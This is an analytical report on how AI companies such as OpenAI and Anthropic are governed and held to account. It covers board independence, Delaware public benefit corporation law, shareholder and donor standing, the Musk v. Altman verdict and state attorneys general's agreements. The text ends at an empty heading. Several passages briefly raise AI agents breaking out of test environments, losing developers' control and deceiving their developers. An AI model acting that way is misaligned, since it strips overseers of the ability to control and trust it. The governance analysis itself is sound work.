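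Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, which the Foundation has no obligation to do itself. But if the committee has nobody of its own to interpret the company's tests, it has to trust the people it oversees to interpret them.

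Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees at Anthropic, joined the Foundation's board and the committee on 9 September 2026. He worked at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop a standard method of training language models on human feedback. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable.

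His appointment gives the committee the technical expertise that Anthropic's current trustees seem to lack. He can tell whether a safety report addresses the right questions, but he is only one director and will need people to check the answers.

### Directors who supervise themselves

Kolter and Christiano are the only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who do not also sit on the company's board. Dismissing a company director takes a majority of six, so the two would need four votes from that director's colleagues on the company's board.

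Not For Private Gain argues that the power to appoint and remove directors is effectively meaningless as a form of nonprofit control if the directors on both boards are loyal mainly to the company. The power would mainly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. Special voting rights can protect a mission or entrench a board, depending on who holds them. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering such rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover by Musk.

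Many of the directors also do business with OpenAI. Before Christiano arrived, Not For Private Gain found that six of the Foundation's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, a major customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY, banks that are also customers. According to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026), their appointments added Wall Street credentials ahead of a possible stock market debut.

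OpenAI promised that most of the company's directors would be independent, but the company's own board decides whether a director's outside interests compromise that independence. Directors who sit on both boards must attend annual training on their duties to each, which the company's chief compliance officer helps provide.

Kolter has no seat on the company's board, but his right to attend its meetings and receive the directors' papers gives him much of the information that directors have. This weakens one possible defense of the overlap, that a separate board would know too little about the company.

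### A year under the agreements

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements. Staff at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, two advocacy groups that had opposed the restructuring, wrote the review.

| Finding | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation keeps its Class N shares; the committee can delay models |
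| Presumed compliant | 8 | The committee's approval contract; its chair's right to attend company meetings |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others |
| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict of interest policies and committees of independent directors |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule; staff and resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors |
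| To be determined | 2 | A second director who sits only on the Foundation's board; the first public report on the mission |

Even these critics found no definite breach or overdue item, but they could confirm full compliance with only five commitments. They mostly had no evidence either way for the eight they presumed OpenAI had kept.

The review also criticised the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. OpenAI had said it would review the policy at least once a year but had not updated it since April 2025, so it still did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. The policy also did not specify safeguards for models with critical capabilities, although OpenAI had now put Astra in that category. OpenAI had promised in August to update the policy. The committee is charged with reviewing safety practices, so it could have asked for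 an update sooner. It may have done so, but its requests are not public.

The two undecided commitments were due in late October. *OpenAI Report Card*, by other critics, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the deadline for a second Foundation-only director with about six weeks to spare.

The memorandum is somewhat ambiguous about whether adding Christiano met the requirement. It required "at least one current NFP director" besides the committee's chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year. If "current" means a director in office in October 2025, adding Christiano was not enough, and OpenAI should have taken one of its existing directors off the company's board. But Not For Private Gain had urged OpenAI to meet the requirement by appointing somebody new. Allowing a new appointee also brings in an outsider, which seems closer to the purpose of the rule.

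OpenAI had not published the public report by September, and it is unclear whether it has done so since. Delaware law does not require PBCs to report publicly on their mission, so the obligation comes from the agreements. Not For Private Gain called for the report to disclose the committee's contract, its resources and each occasion on which it delayed a model. OpenAI could leave all of that out and still comply, because the memorandum requires only a report that demonstrates progress toward the mission. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has now sued OpenAI over its safety practices, so more information may emerge in court.

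### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit has used its greatest power once, and it had to back down within days. On 17 November 2023, its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Four of the six directors supported the decision: D'Angelo, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The nonprofit reportedly owned only about 2% of the company at the time, but it had full legal control, so it did not need the investors' permission.

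Not For Private Gain cites a Reuters report that investors considered suing the board. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put at risk.

By 22 November Altman had a deal to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. A law firm later reviewed the affair and concluded that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He rejoined the board in March 2024.

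The directors noticed what they believed was a problem, had the authority to act, decided quickly and gave a clear order. They failed at the last step of enforcement, which was getting people to obey. Their opponents did not have to win in court because they could take away the staff and money that made the company worth controlling.

The board could have refused to give in. Toner reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. But if the employees had left as they threatened to, many of them would probably have built the same systems at Microsoft, with no nonprofit in charge. Microsoft's offer therefore put pressure even on directors who did not care about the company's value.

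Better preparation might have changed the result. The board gave few reasons for its decision, didn't win over the staff or the major investors beforehand, and went through two interim chief executives in three days. A board that published strong evidence of misconduct might have kept enough employees to hold out.

Firing a popular chief executive is also far more drastic than delaying a model. Few engineers would resign because a release slipped by a few weeks, which may be why Kolter's committee got its way when the 2023 board did not. The committee's requests would meet more resistance if a delay threatened OpenAI's lead or a large part of its employees' wealth.

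The committee's chair now has firmer rights to information than the 2023 directors seem to have had. Toner later said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The mission-only rule would also help directors defend a safety decision in court. But employees can still leave for a competitor and investors can still refuse to invest more, so the pressure that worked in 2023 could work again.

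### Is the Foundation outside OpenAI?

OpenAI's answer, as far as the restructuring agreements show, relies on the directors' legal duties and their independence from management. The Foundation's directors must act for the mission and the public. Altman is the only one of them who works for the company, and the memorandum describes the company's independent directors as "ensuring strong, objective oversight". On this view, a person can sit on both boards and owe different duties to each, as directors of a parent company and its subsidiary often do.

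An ordinary parent company and its subsidiary usually both aim to make money, whereas the Foundation is there for the occasions when the mission conflicts with the company's profits. On those occasions, a director who has approved a risky release for the company would have to judge the same decision afresh for the Foundation. Annual training may remind directors of the difference between the two roles, but it will not make them impartial about a decision they have already made.

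The Foundation is legally separate from the company, but in practice most of its board is not outside the project. The committee is closer to being an outside guardian, since it has an outside chair and now a second outside member. Whether those two could halt a release against the other members' wishes depends on the committee's size and voting rules.

The Foundation could strengthen the committee by filling most of its seats with directors who do not sit on the company's board. It would first have to appoint more such directors, and most of the votes for them would have to come from people who sit on both boards.

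## Shareholders and donors who sue

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's nonprofit can replace directors without going to court. Most shareholders cannot, because other people hold the deciding votes. Donors have no votes, so they too have to rely on the courts. A shareholder with a large enough stake in a public benefit corporation can sue over its purpose, but a donor to a charity usually cannot sue, however large the gift.

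### The duty to balance

Delaware has allowed PBCs since 2013, under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*. Section 362 requires the certificate of incorporation to name at least one specific public benefit. Section 365 requires the directors to balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct.

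The statute doesn't specify how to weigh these interests, so a board could put safety first or give it very little weight, and claim either way to have balanced all three. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, experts told Boston 25 News that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come if the public benefit becomes costly.

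Section 365 also protects directors who get the balance wrong. They satisfy their duties if a decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Under this kind of rule, called a safe harbour, a judge looks mainly at how the board reached its decision and leaves the balance itself to the directors.

A director can own the company's stock and still count as "disinterested", unless that ownership would create a conflict of interest in an ordinary company. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), the seven founders' combined stakes were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. A founder on the board who voted for a lucrative but risky release would probably still count as disinterested if they gained only through a rise in the share price.

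This freedom helps directors who want to defend the mission. When the board of an ordinary Delaware company sells control, it must try to get the best price. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Boston 25 News that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's very high offer, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run the site. The directors of a PBC could refuse such an offer, but the same freedom protects a board that gives the mission very little weight.

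### Why the public cannot sue

Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. Under Section 367, plaintiffs can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they own enough stock. The people an AGI company promises to benefit therefore cannot sue under these sections when it neglects them.

Suppose criminals used a company's model to shut down a city's water supply. The city could sue for negligence and might win compensation if it proved that the company owed it a duty of care. But the city could not ask the court to rule that the directors had failed to balance the public's interests against profit.

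An earlier text, in Justia's *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019), made the bar less explicit. It only gave large enough shareholders the right to bring a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf. A smaller shareholder could have argued that other kinds of suit were still possible. The current text rules out that argument by covering "any other type of action."

### The price of a lawsuit

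Plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, they need either 2% or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less. For a listed company worth *V*, the threshold is therefore

*T* = min(0.02*V*, $2 million).

2% of *V* equals $2 million when *V* is $100 million, so $2 million in shares is enough to sue any listed PBC worth more than that. Under the statute, the dollar figure applies only to listed PBCs, although CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026) gives the two figures as alternatives for PBCs in general.

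Anthropic's listing on 19 November made an enormous difference. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the company's value at the $83 offer price at about $1.1 trillion, counting only outstanding shares. The more familiar figure of $1.5 trillion is fully diluted, meaning it includes shares that Anthropic may have to issue later, such as to employees with stock options. Section 367 refers to outstanding shares, so the lower figure applies.

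At that price, 2% of Anthropic was worth about $22 billion, while 24,097 shares were worth $2 million. The price rose to $97.17 by the end of the first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), so a group then needed only 20,583 shares to reach $2 million.

| Company | Approximate value | 2% of that value | Holding needed to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
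| Anthropic, at the offer price | $1.1 trillion | $22 billion | $2 million |
| Anthropic, at the first day's close | $1.3 trillion | $26 billion | $2 million |
| OpenAI, unlisted | $852 billion | $17 billion | $17 billion |

Shareholders can pool their holdings, so 241 people with 100 shares each could have met the threshold at the offer price. Some of Anthropic's employees may hold enough shares to meet it alone. They would be well-informed plaintiffs, but they would be suing over their own bosses' conduct.

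The row for OpenAI uses the valuation in The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, from May 2026. Few investors hold the $17 billion of OpenAI stock needed to sue. The OpenAI Foundation does, but it has little need to sue because it can replace the board. The Korea Times expects attention to turn to OpenAI as the next major AI company to list. Once OpenAI lists, the threshold will fall to $2 million.

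Before Anthropic listed, only its largest investors could have met the threshold. Amazon and Google each hold more than $100 billion of its stock, but they also supply it with computing power and would lose business if a court slowed the company down. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. The listing let people without business ties to the company sue.

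The Long-Term Benefit Trust apparently still can't sue over the balancing duty, because its one Class T share is far less than 2% of the outstanding shares and has no market price. The trustees would have to obtain ordinary stock or find a shareholder willing to sue. They can replace most of the board, so they may never need a lawsuit, but one could help if the directors they had chosen ignored them.

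Besides holding enough stock, plaintiffs in a derivative suit must have owned shares when the conduct they complain of took place (section 327). Someone who bought Anthropic stock in November cannot bring such a suit over a decision the board made in June. Plaintiffs must also first ask the board to take up the claim, or show why it could not consider the request fairly. To show that, they usually have to establish that at least half the directors have a conflict or face a serious risk of liability, which the safe harbour makes hard to do.

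### What shareholders can find out

Section 366 requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement about its public benefit at least once every two years. The statement must set out the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts about how the company has done by those standards, and an assessment of its success.

The board chooses both the objectives and the standards, so an AI company could measure how many hospitals use its models and leave out how often the models deceive their users. CNA points out that the law requires no independent audit. The certificate or bylaws can require publication, outside certification or more frequent statements, but the statute does not. A company could also develop and retire several models in the two years between statements.

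Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law gives shareholders a right to inspect a company's books and records, even if they own only one share. They need a proper purpose, and those who want to investigate wrongdoing must show a credible basis for suspecting it. Press reports or a whistleblower's account might provide one.

Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in 2025. Judges had sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails when formal records did not explain what the board had done. The amended law limits most requests to a list of formal documents, such as the certificate of incorporation, board minutes, materials given to directors in connection with board action, and questionnaires about directors' independence. A judge can order other specific records only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that those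 records are necessary.

Board papers might be enough to show that directors approved a model without seeing its safety test results. They would be much less useful if management had never told the board about a serious flaw that an engineer found. The evidence would then be in messages and test logs, which a shareholder would struggle to obtain. A company can also attach confidentiality conditions to the documents it hands over, so the public may learn nothing.

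### The first ruling on directors' duties

For 13 years no court gave direct guidance on what a PBC's directors owe anyone. According to CNA, the craft marketplace Etsy explained in 2017 that legal uncertainty was one reason it did not pursue conversion to a PBC. The first decision came on 29 July 2026, as Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) noted in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. (Amy Simmerman is one of the lawyers who helped design Anthropic's trust.)

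The case concerned a financing deal at MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students. MPower needed at least $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025 to keep its promises to lenders. Two investment funds that already owned about a quarter of its stock offered $20 million, on condition that they could turn nearly $109 million of MPower's debt into shares. The price was $2.04 a share, later raised to $2.25, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. The deal would leave the funds with about 85% of the company.

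Shareholders with more than half the stock objected to the deal and asked for a vote. MPower's chief executive and its lawyers also recommended a vote, but a committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one. Holders of nearly 30% of the stock then sued the committee, and also sued the funds for helping the committee.

The plaintiffs lost at the first stage. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) held that the safe harbour protected the committee. The plaintiffs had conceded that its members were disinterested and alleged only that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal. That allegation concerned shareholders' money, one of the three interests the directors had to balance. The plaintiffs later argued that the committee had done no balancing at all, but they had not put this in their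 complaint and had no facts to support it.

Cook criticised the plaintiffs for not using section 220 to look for those facts. He also treated the "ordinary, sound judgment" test as a question of waste, which a plaintiff can prove only if the company received essentially nothing for what it gave. MPower had received the cash it urgently needed.

An AGI company would easily pass that last test. Almost any model release brings in revenue or useful knowledge, so a shareholder who objected to one would have to show that the directors had a conflict of interest or were uninformed. The shareholder might have a case if the board had released a model without asking for its safety results, but probably not if the directors had read an alarming report, discussed it for an afternoon and released the model anyway.

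One sentence in the ruling could make even the first of these cases difficult. Cook wrote that plaintiffs who call directors uninformed must allege facts about "the three interests" the directors have to balance. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) reads this as requiring plaintiffs to allege that the directors were uninformed about all three. Under that reading, a board that studied its finances carefully and ignored safety would count as informed. Another judge may well reject it, since a director can hardly balance an interest without knowing anything about it.

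The decision leaves room for better-prepared plaintiffs. Gibson Dunn warns its clients not to read too much into the ruling, because the complaint conceded so much and was filed without an inspection of the company's records. Cook also left open whether courts should review a PBC's change of control more strictly than its other decisions. Nobody in the case claimed that the company had betrayed its students, so Delaware courts still haven't ruled on a board accused of abandoning its mission.

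OpenAI's certificate might let a shareholder avoid the safe harbour, which covers decisions that involve the balancing duty. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, so arguably they have nothing to balance. A shareholder could then claim to be enforcing the certificate rather than the balancing duty, which might avoid the 2% threshold as well. OpenAI would probably reply that its rule is a special version of the balancing duty. No court has decided the question.

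### What a shareholder can win

Directors will rarely have to pay damages. Delaware lets companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365, a director who has no conflict of interest but fails to balance competing interests properly is not treated as disloyal or acting in bad faith for the purposes of the exemption, unless the certificate provides otherwise. The founders of an AGI project could therefore use the certificate to expose directors to damages, but few people would want to join such a board.

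The safe harbour can also protect outsiders. Because the MPower committee had legally done nothing wrong, the two funds could not be liable for helping it. Gibson Dunn considers this protection stronger than Delaware's other safe harbours. A cloud company that pressed a PBC's board to release a model early could benefit in the same way, though if the company controlled the PBC, shareholders might still have a claim over the company's own conduct.

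The remaining remedies are mostly court orders. A judge could block a transaction, declare that the directors had breached their duty, or order them to decide again with better information. None of these would guarantee a safer decision, since the directors could consider the evidence properly and reach the same result.

An order would also have to come in time. The MPower plaintiffs sued in August 2025, more than four months after the committee approved the deal. The court refused to expedite the case, which was dismissed almost a year after they sued. A shareholder trying to stop a release would need an emergency order within days, based on whatever evidence was already available.

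Money also affects who brings these cases. Lawyers often take shareholder suits without charging upfront, hoping for a share of what they win. If a suit produces only an order to reconsider, there is no money to share. Judges can still award fees for a useful result, but the amount is harder to predict. An advocacy group could cover its own costs and would keep its $2 million of stock, though the stock might lose value.

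Listing also exposes Anthropic to suits under federal securities law, where damages are common. If the company misled investors about a model's safety and its shares fell when the truth came out, the investors could sue for their losses. The threat gives management a strong reason to describe its safety work accurately. But securities law doesn't require the work to be good, and any damages would go to investors, not to people the model had harmed.

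Even if a shareholder wins in court, the company may later drop its purpose. Gibson Dunn notes that since 2020, Delaware's statute has not required a supermajority of stockholders to turn a PBC into an ordinary company. The trust's directors could probably block such a change at Anthropic, and the Foundation could block it at OpenAI, so these guardians protect the purpose that shareholders would sue to enforce.

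### Letting the charter name the plaintiff

Many other states based their laws on the Model Benefit Corporation Legislation, a draft statute promoted by B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies companies' social and environmental practices. Section 305 of the draft makes a "benefit enforcement proceeding" the only way to sue over a company's public benefit. It also lets the company's articles or bylaws name people who may bring such a proceeding.

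| | Delaware | Model Legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders who may sue | Holders of 2%, or of $2 million if the company is listed | Holders of 2% of a class or series |
| When the holding counts | On the day of the suit | At the time of the act complained of |
| Others who may sue | None under the balancing duty | The company, holders of 5% of its parent, and anyone the articles or bylaws name |
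| Damages from the company for failing its purpose | The statute does not rule them out | None |
| Report on the public benefit | To stockholders, at least every two years | To shareholders and the public, every year |

Under the Model Legislation, an AGI project could give a university or a safety institute the right to sue without selling it any shares. This would solve the standing problem for people who care about the mission but own no stock. The named organization would sue on the company's behalf and could seek a court order but not damages.

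The model has no $2 million alternative, so in a company worth as much as Anthropic, a shareholder not named in the articles could still need billions of dollars of stock to sue. If the articles named nobody, Delaware's rule would be far easier to meet. The project's founders would also have to protect the clause from amendment, because shareholders who disliked the named plaintiff could otherwise vote to remove the clause. The university would need a separate right to information, because a right to sue does not include one.

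States have changed the model law as they adopted it, so the law of the state where a project incorporates matters more. In Delaware, a certificate of incorporation probably cannot give someone without stock the right to enforce the balancing duty, because section 367 bars every such suit by plaintiffs who own less stock than the threshold. A listed company could still get a similar result by giving its chosen guardian $2 million of shares.

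### Why donors usually have no case

People who give money to a charity generally can't sue over how the charity uses it. The law treats them as having no further interest in the gift once they have made it, and attorneys general enforce the charity's purpose on behalf of the public. This rule protects charities from lawsuits by disappointed donors, but it also leaves donors with little recourse if a charity abandons the mission they funded.

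A charity's own directors or trustees are the clearest exception. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court let a minority of a college's trustees sue the majority, who wanted to turn the college into a conventional medical school. The same court held in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023) that directors who have sued keep their standing after their terms end, since a board could otherwise end a lawsuit by voting the plaintiff out.

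This exception could matter at OpenAI. On the Foundation's board, Kolter and Christiano are outnumbered by directors who also sit on the company's board, but under the *Holt* rule either could sue alone. The Foundation is incorporated in Delaware, so a court would first have to decide which state's rule applied.

People with a special interest in a charity can sometimes sue as well. Courts look for a small, well-defined group with a stake that the general public does not share, such as the residents of a charitable home. OpenAI's mission is meant to benefit all of humanity, which is not such a group.

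Donors can also protect themselves in advance with a written agreement that gives them the right to take the money back or enforce a condition if the charity changes course. Many states let the person who created a charitable trust sue to enforce it. A donor with neither protection can ask an attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name. In California, the donor pays for such a suit, but the attorney general keeps control of it.

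### Musk v. Altman

Musk contributed $38 million to OpenAI in its early years through an intermediary, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). He left its board in 2018, six years before he brought his federal lawsuit, so he could not sue as a director. He argued instead that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had breached by building a profitable business on top of it. He also claimed the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves, and he accused Microsoft of helping.

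OpenAI answered that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations and that it had needed a commercial structure to raise enough money. Its lawyers also pointed out that Musk had once proposed a for-profit structure himself, provided he controlled it.

Musk asked the court to make the defendants give up as much as $134 billion, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), or $150 billion by other reports. He also asked it to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership and undo the 2025 restructuring. Undoing the restructuring became harder as the case went on. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined in March 2025 to halt it before trial, OpenAI completed it that October, and the company was worth $852 billion by the time of the verdict.

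The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it at once and dismissed his claims. The Decoder reports that she found substantial evidence for the jury's conclusion and had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot."

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. He sued in August 2024, so the first claim had to concern harm he suffered after August 2021, and the second harm after August 2022. A third claim had a cut-off of November 2021. Musk testified that he did not understand the full extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023. OpenAI replied that someone so closely involved in its early work should have known much sooner, and the jury agreed.

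The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, so nobody decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The court never ruled on whether the defendants had unlawfully enriched themselves. The ruling left OpenAI's structure in place (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*, 2026).

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Even if he persuaded that court that he had sued in time, he would probably need another trial to establish that OpenAI had done anything wrong. His company xAI already had a separate appeal under way there that summer, trying to revive a lawsuit that accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

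Time limits on lawsuits are especially a problem when a project drifts from its purpose gradually. OpenAI added a commercial arm, took Microsoft's money and restructured over several years. A founder who sued at the first step would have had little harm to show, but waiting until the harm was obvious might have meant missing the deadline. Well-informed founders are in the worst position, because a court will expect them to have noticed sooner. Outsiders could more plausibly claim ignorance, but they usually have no standing to sue.

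The lawsuit did produce information that the public might not have learned otherwise, such as Kolter's testimony about the delayed models. A plaintiff who loses can therefore still help other guardians, if the case reaches trial.

### Plaintiffs with something to gain

OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called Musk's suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor." Musk had founded xAI in 2023, a year before he sued, and a victory could have crippled OpenAI, its rival. Musk had also proposed taking control of OpenAI himself, which makes it harder to see him as a disinterested defender of the charity.

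His claims could be true whatever his motives. A competitor has the money for a long lawsuit and the expertise to know what to look for, and a judge can test its evidence like anyone else's. Motives matter more for the remedy, because a rival gains if a court removes a talented chief executive or ties up a company's funds, whether or not the mission benefits. A rival may also drop a strong case in exchange for money or computing power, for example.

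Shareholders have mixed motives too. The MPower plaintiffs had invested in a company with a social purpose, but they complained about the size of their stake. Anthropic's shareholders might sue over a dangerous release because they feared a disaster that would ruin the company. They would have less reason to sue if the release made the company richer and most of the risk fell on other people.

Supporters of private suits usually reply that they are useful because officials may do nothing. An attorney general may lack staff, fear a political fight or decide that a large local employer deserves some leniency. OpenAI is only a partial example. California and Delaware did intervene in its restructuring, and their agreements kept the nonprofit in control. But the states negotiated over OpenAI's future structure, while Musk went to trial to recover what he said insiders had already taken.

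A court can limit the damage a self-interested plaintiff does. Delaware judges must approve the settlement of a derivative suit, and other shareholders can object to it. A donor who sues on his own behalf generally faces no such check. If courts allowed more donors to sue, they could require notice to the attorney general before any settlement and send any money recovered to the charity. The donor would still choose whether to sue, and a donor who had no quarrel with the project's leaders might never do so.

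## Attorneys general

A state attorney general can take a charity to court without being a shareholder, donor or board member. Voters in California, Delaware and Florida elect this official every four years. Two attorneys general matter most for OpenAI: Rob Bonta in California, where it has its headquarters, and Kathy Jennings in Delaware, whose law governs both the nonprofit and the company.

### Why the state protects charities

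Attorneys general enforce charitable purposes because a charity has no owners, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous or too loosely defined to sue. American states adopted this practice from English law. Delaware's attorney general is elected only by the state's voters but represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries wherever they live. In OpenAI's case, those beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

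The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, which critics of OpenAI sent to California Attorney General Bonta, cites *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967) for the state's rule that all of a charity's assets belong to its charitable purpose. It cites a 1999 case for the attorney general's duty to make sure the charity uses them for that purpose. In practice, nobody can easily force an attorney general to sue.

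Most charities in California must register with the attorney general and file annual financial reports. If something looks wrong, the office can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can compel anyone who refuses. The attorney general can also sue to recover misspent assets or enforce the charity's purpose. State law generally allows ten years for such suits, compared with the three years Musk had for his claim of breach of charitable trust.

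Attorneys general cannot dismiss a charity's directors, but they can ask a judge to do it. California's nonprofit law allows this for dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of certain duties. Because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, its directors could argue that Delaware law governs who sits on the board. Jennings can go further and ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of any corporation that abuses its privileges. A judge would be very reluctant to do that to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

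### How a pending deal gave two states leverage

Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert its nonprofit. That December, OpenAI said its commercial arm might become a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would hold a stake but no longer have control. Either Jennings or California's attorney general could have sued to stop the plan.

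The two attorneys general could bargain by withholding their consent, without proving that anyone had broken the law, because OpenAI was in a hurry. SoftBank was leading a $40 billion investment in the company and could reduce its contribution if OpenAI did not change its structure by the end of 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* (2025). A lawsuit could have run past that deadline even if OpenAI eventually won.

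OpenAI gave way on the main point in May 2025 and agreed that the nonprofit would keep control. The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI was also under pressure from Musk's lawsuit and from an April petition to Bonta by more than 50 nonprofits, foundations and labour groups.

Bonta coordinated with Jennings but did not join Musk's lawsuit. Mathew (2025), in *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that Bonta's office declined because it did not see how the suit served the state's public interest. An attorney general can turn down a case for almost any reason, which is a weakness if the office is the only guardian.

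The pending restructuring also gave the two attorneys general a say in chatbot safety. After reports linking chatbot conversations to suicides, they met with OpenAI in September 2025 and wrote to its board. According to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*, they reminded the directors that the restructuring was still under review and urged them to "amplify safety".

Jennings hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and spent months on the revised plan. In late October 2025, about two months before SoftBank's deadline, she and Bonta agreed not to object to it. They lost most of their leverage by agreeing, because a state that wanted to undo the restructuring now would have to persuade a judge to take apart a company in which investors have since put billions of dollars. The attorneys general therefore had to get anything they wanted from OpenAI afterward in writing before agreeing.

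### What they got in writing

California's memorandum of understanding gives its attorney general five main rights.

| Right | Terms | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Senior company staff are available every quarter, or more often as needed, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year | OpenAI supplies the information, and nobody testifies under oath |
| Notice of major changes | 21 days before the Foundation consents to any of four listed changes | There is no express veto |
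| Paid experts | The Foundation reimburses reasonable costs | The experts may review only those four changes |
| Notice about the safety committee | The office hears in advance of material changes to the committee's authority | There is no minimum period |
| A court for disputes | The Superior Court in San Francisco | A judge must choose the remedy |

OpenAI must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before a change in who controls the company, a change to its mission, a material cut in the rights of the Foundation's Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days start only when the notice contains all the material facts, so OpenAI cannot use up the time with a vague letter. Three weeks should be enough for the attorney general to ask a judge to block a bad deal.

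Bonta's office must also receive the contract that gives the safety committee its power over releases, along with any material amendments. The contract is not available to the public.

Other clauses help the attorney general if OpenAI was not candid. His decision not to object depended on the accuracy of what the company had told him, and he kept all his other legal rights. OpenAI cannot cancel the memorandum without his written consent. But the only parties to it are the attorney general and the nonprofit Foundation, so promises about the company's conduct probably bind the company only through the Foundation's control of it.

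Delaware secured many of the same commitments. Its attorney general is also to receive advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, but the state's announcement does not specify a notice period or a court.

Both officials negotiated mainly over who would control OpenAI, and the gaps in California's rights reflect that. OpenAI must give three weeks' notice before moving its headquarters to Nevada, but no clause requires it to report that its agents have broken out of a test environment. The attorney general has no right to inspect or test a model, and cannot use the paid experts to interpret a safety report. The memorandum also sets no penalties, so if OpenAI broke a promise, a judge would probably just order it to comply.

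OpenAI agreed to provide "timely information about its operations" before the regular meetings. Bonta could argue that this covers a serious incident, but the commitment sets no deadline and lets OpenAI decide what is worth mentioning.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act fills part of the gap. As passed in 2025, it requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days of discovering them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could therefore lose control of its agents many times without clearly having to report it.

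### The Hugging Face attack

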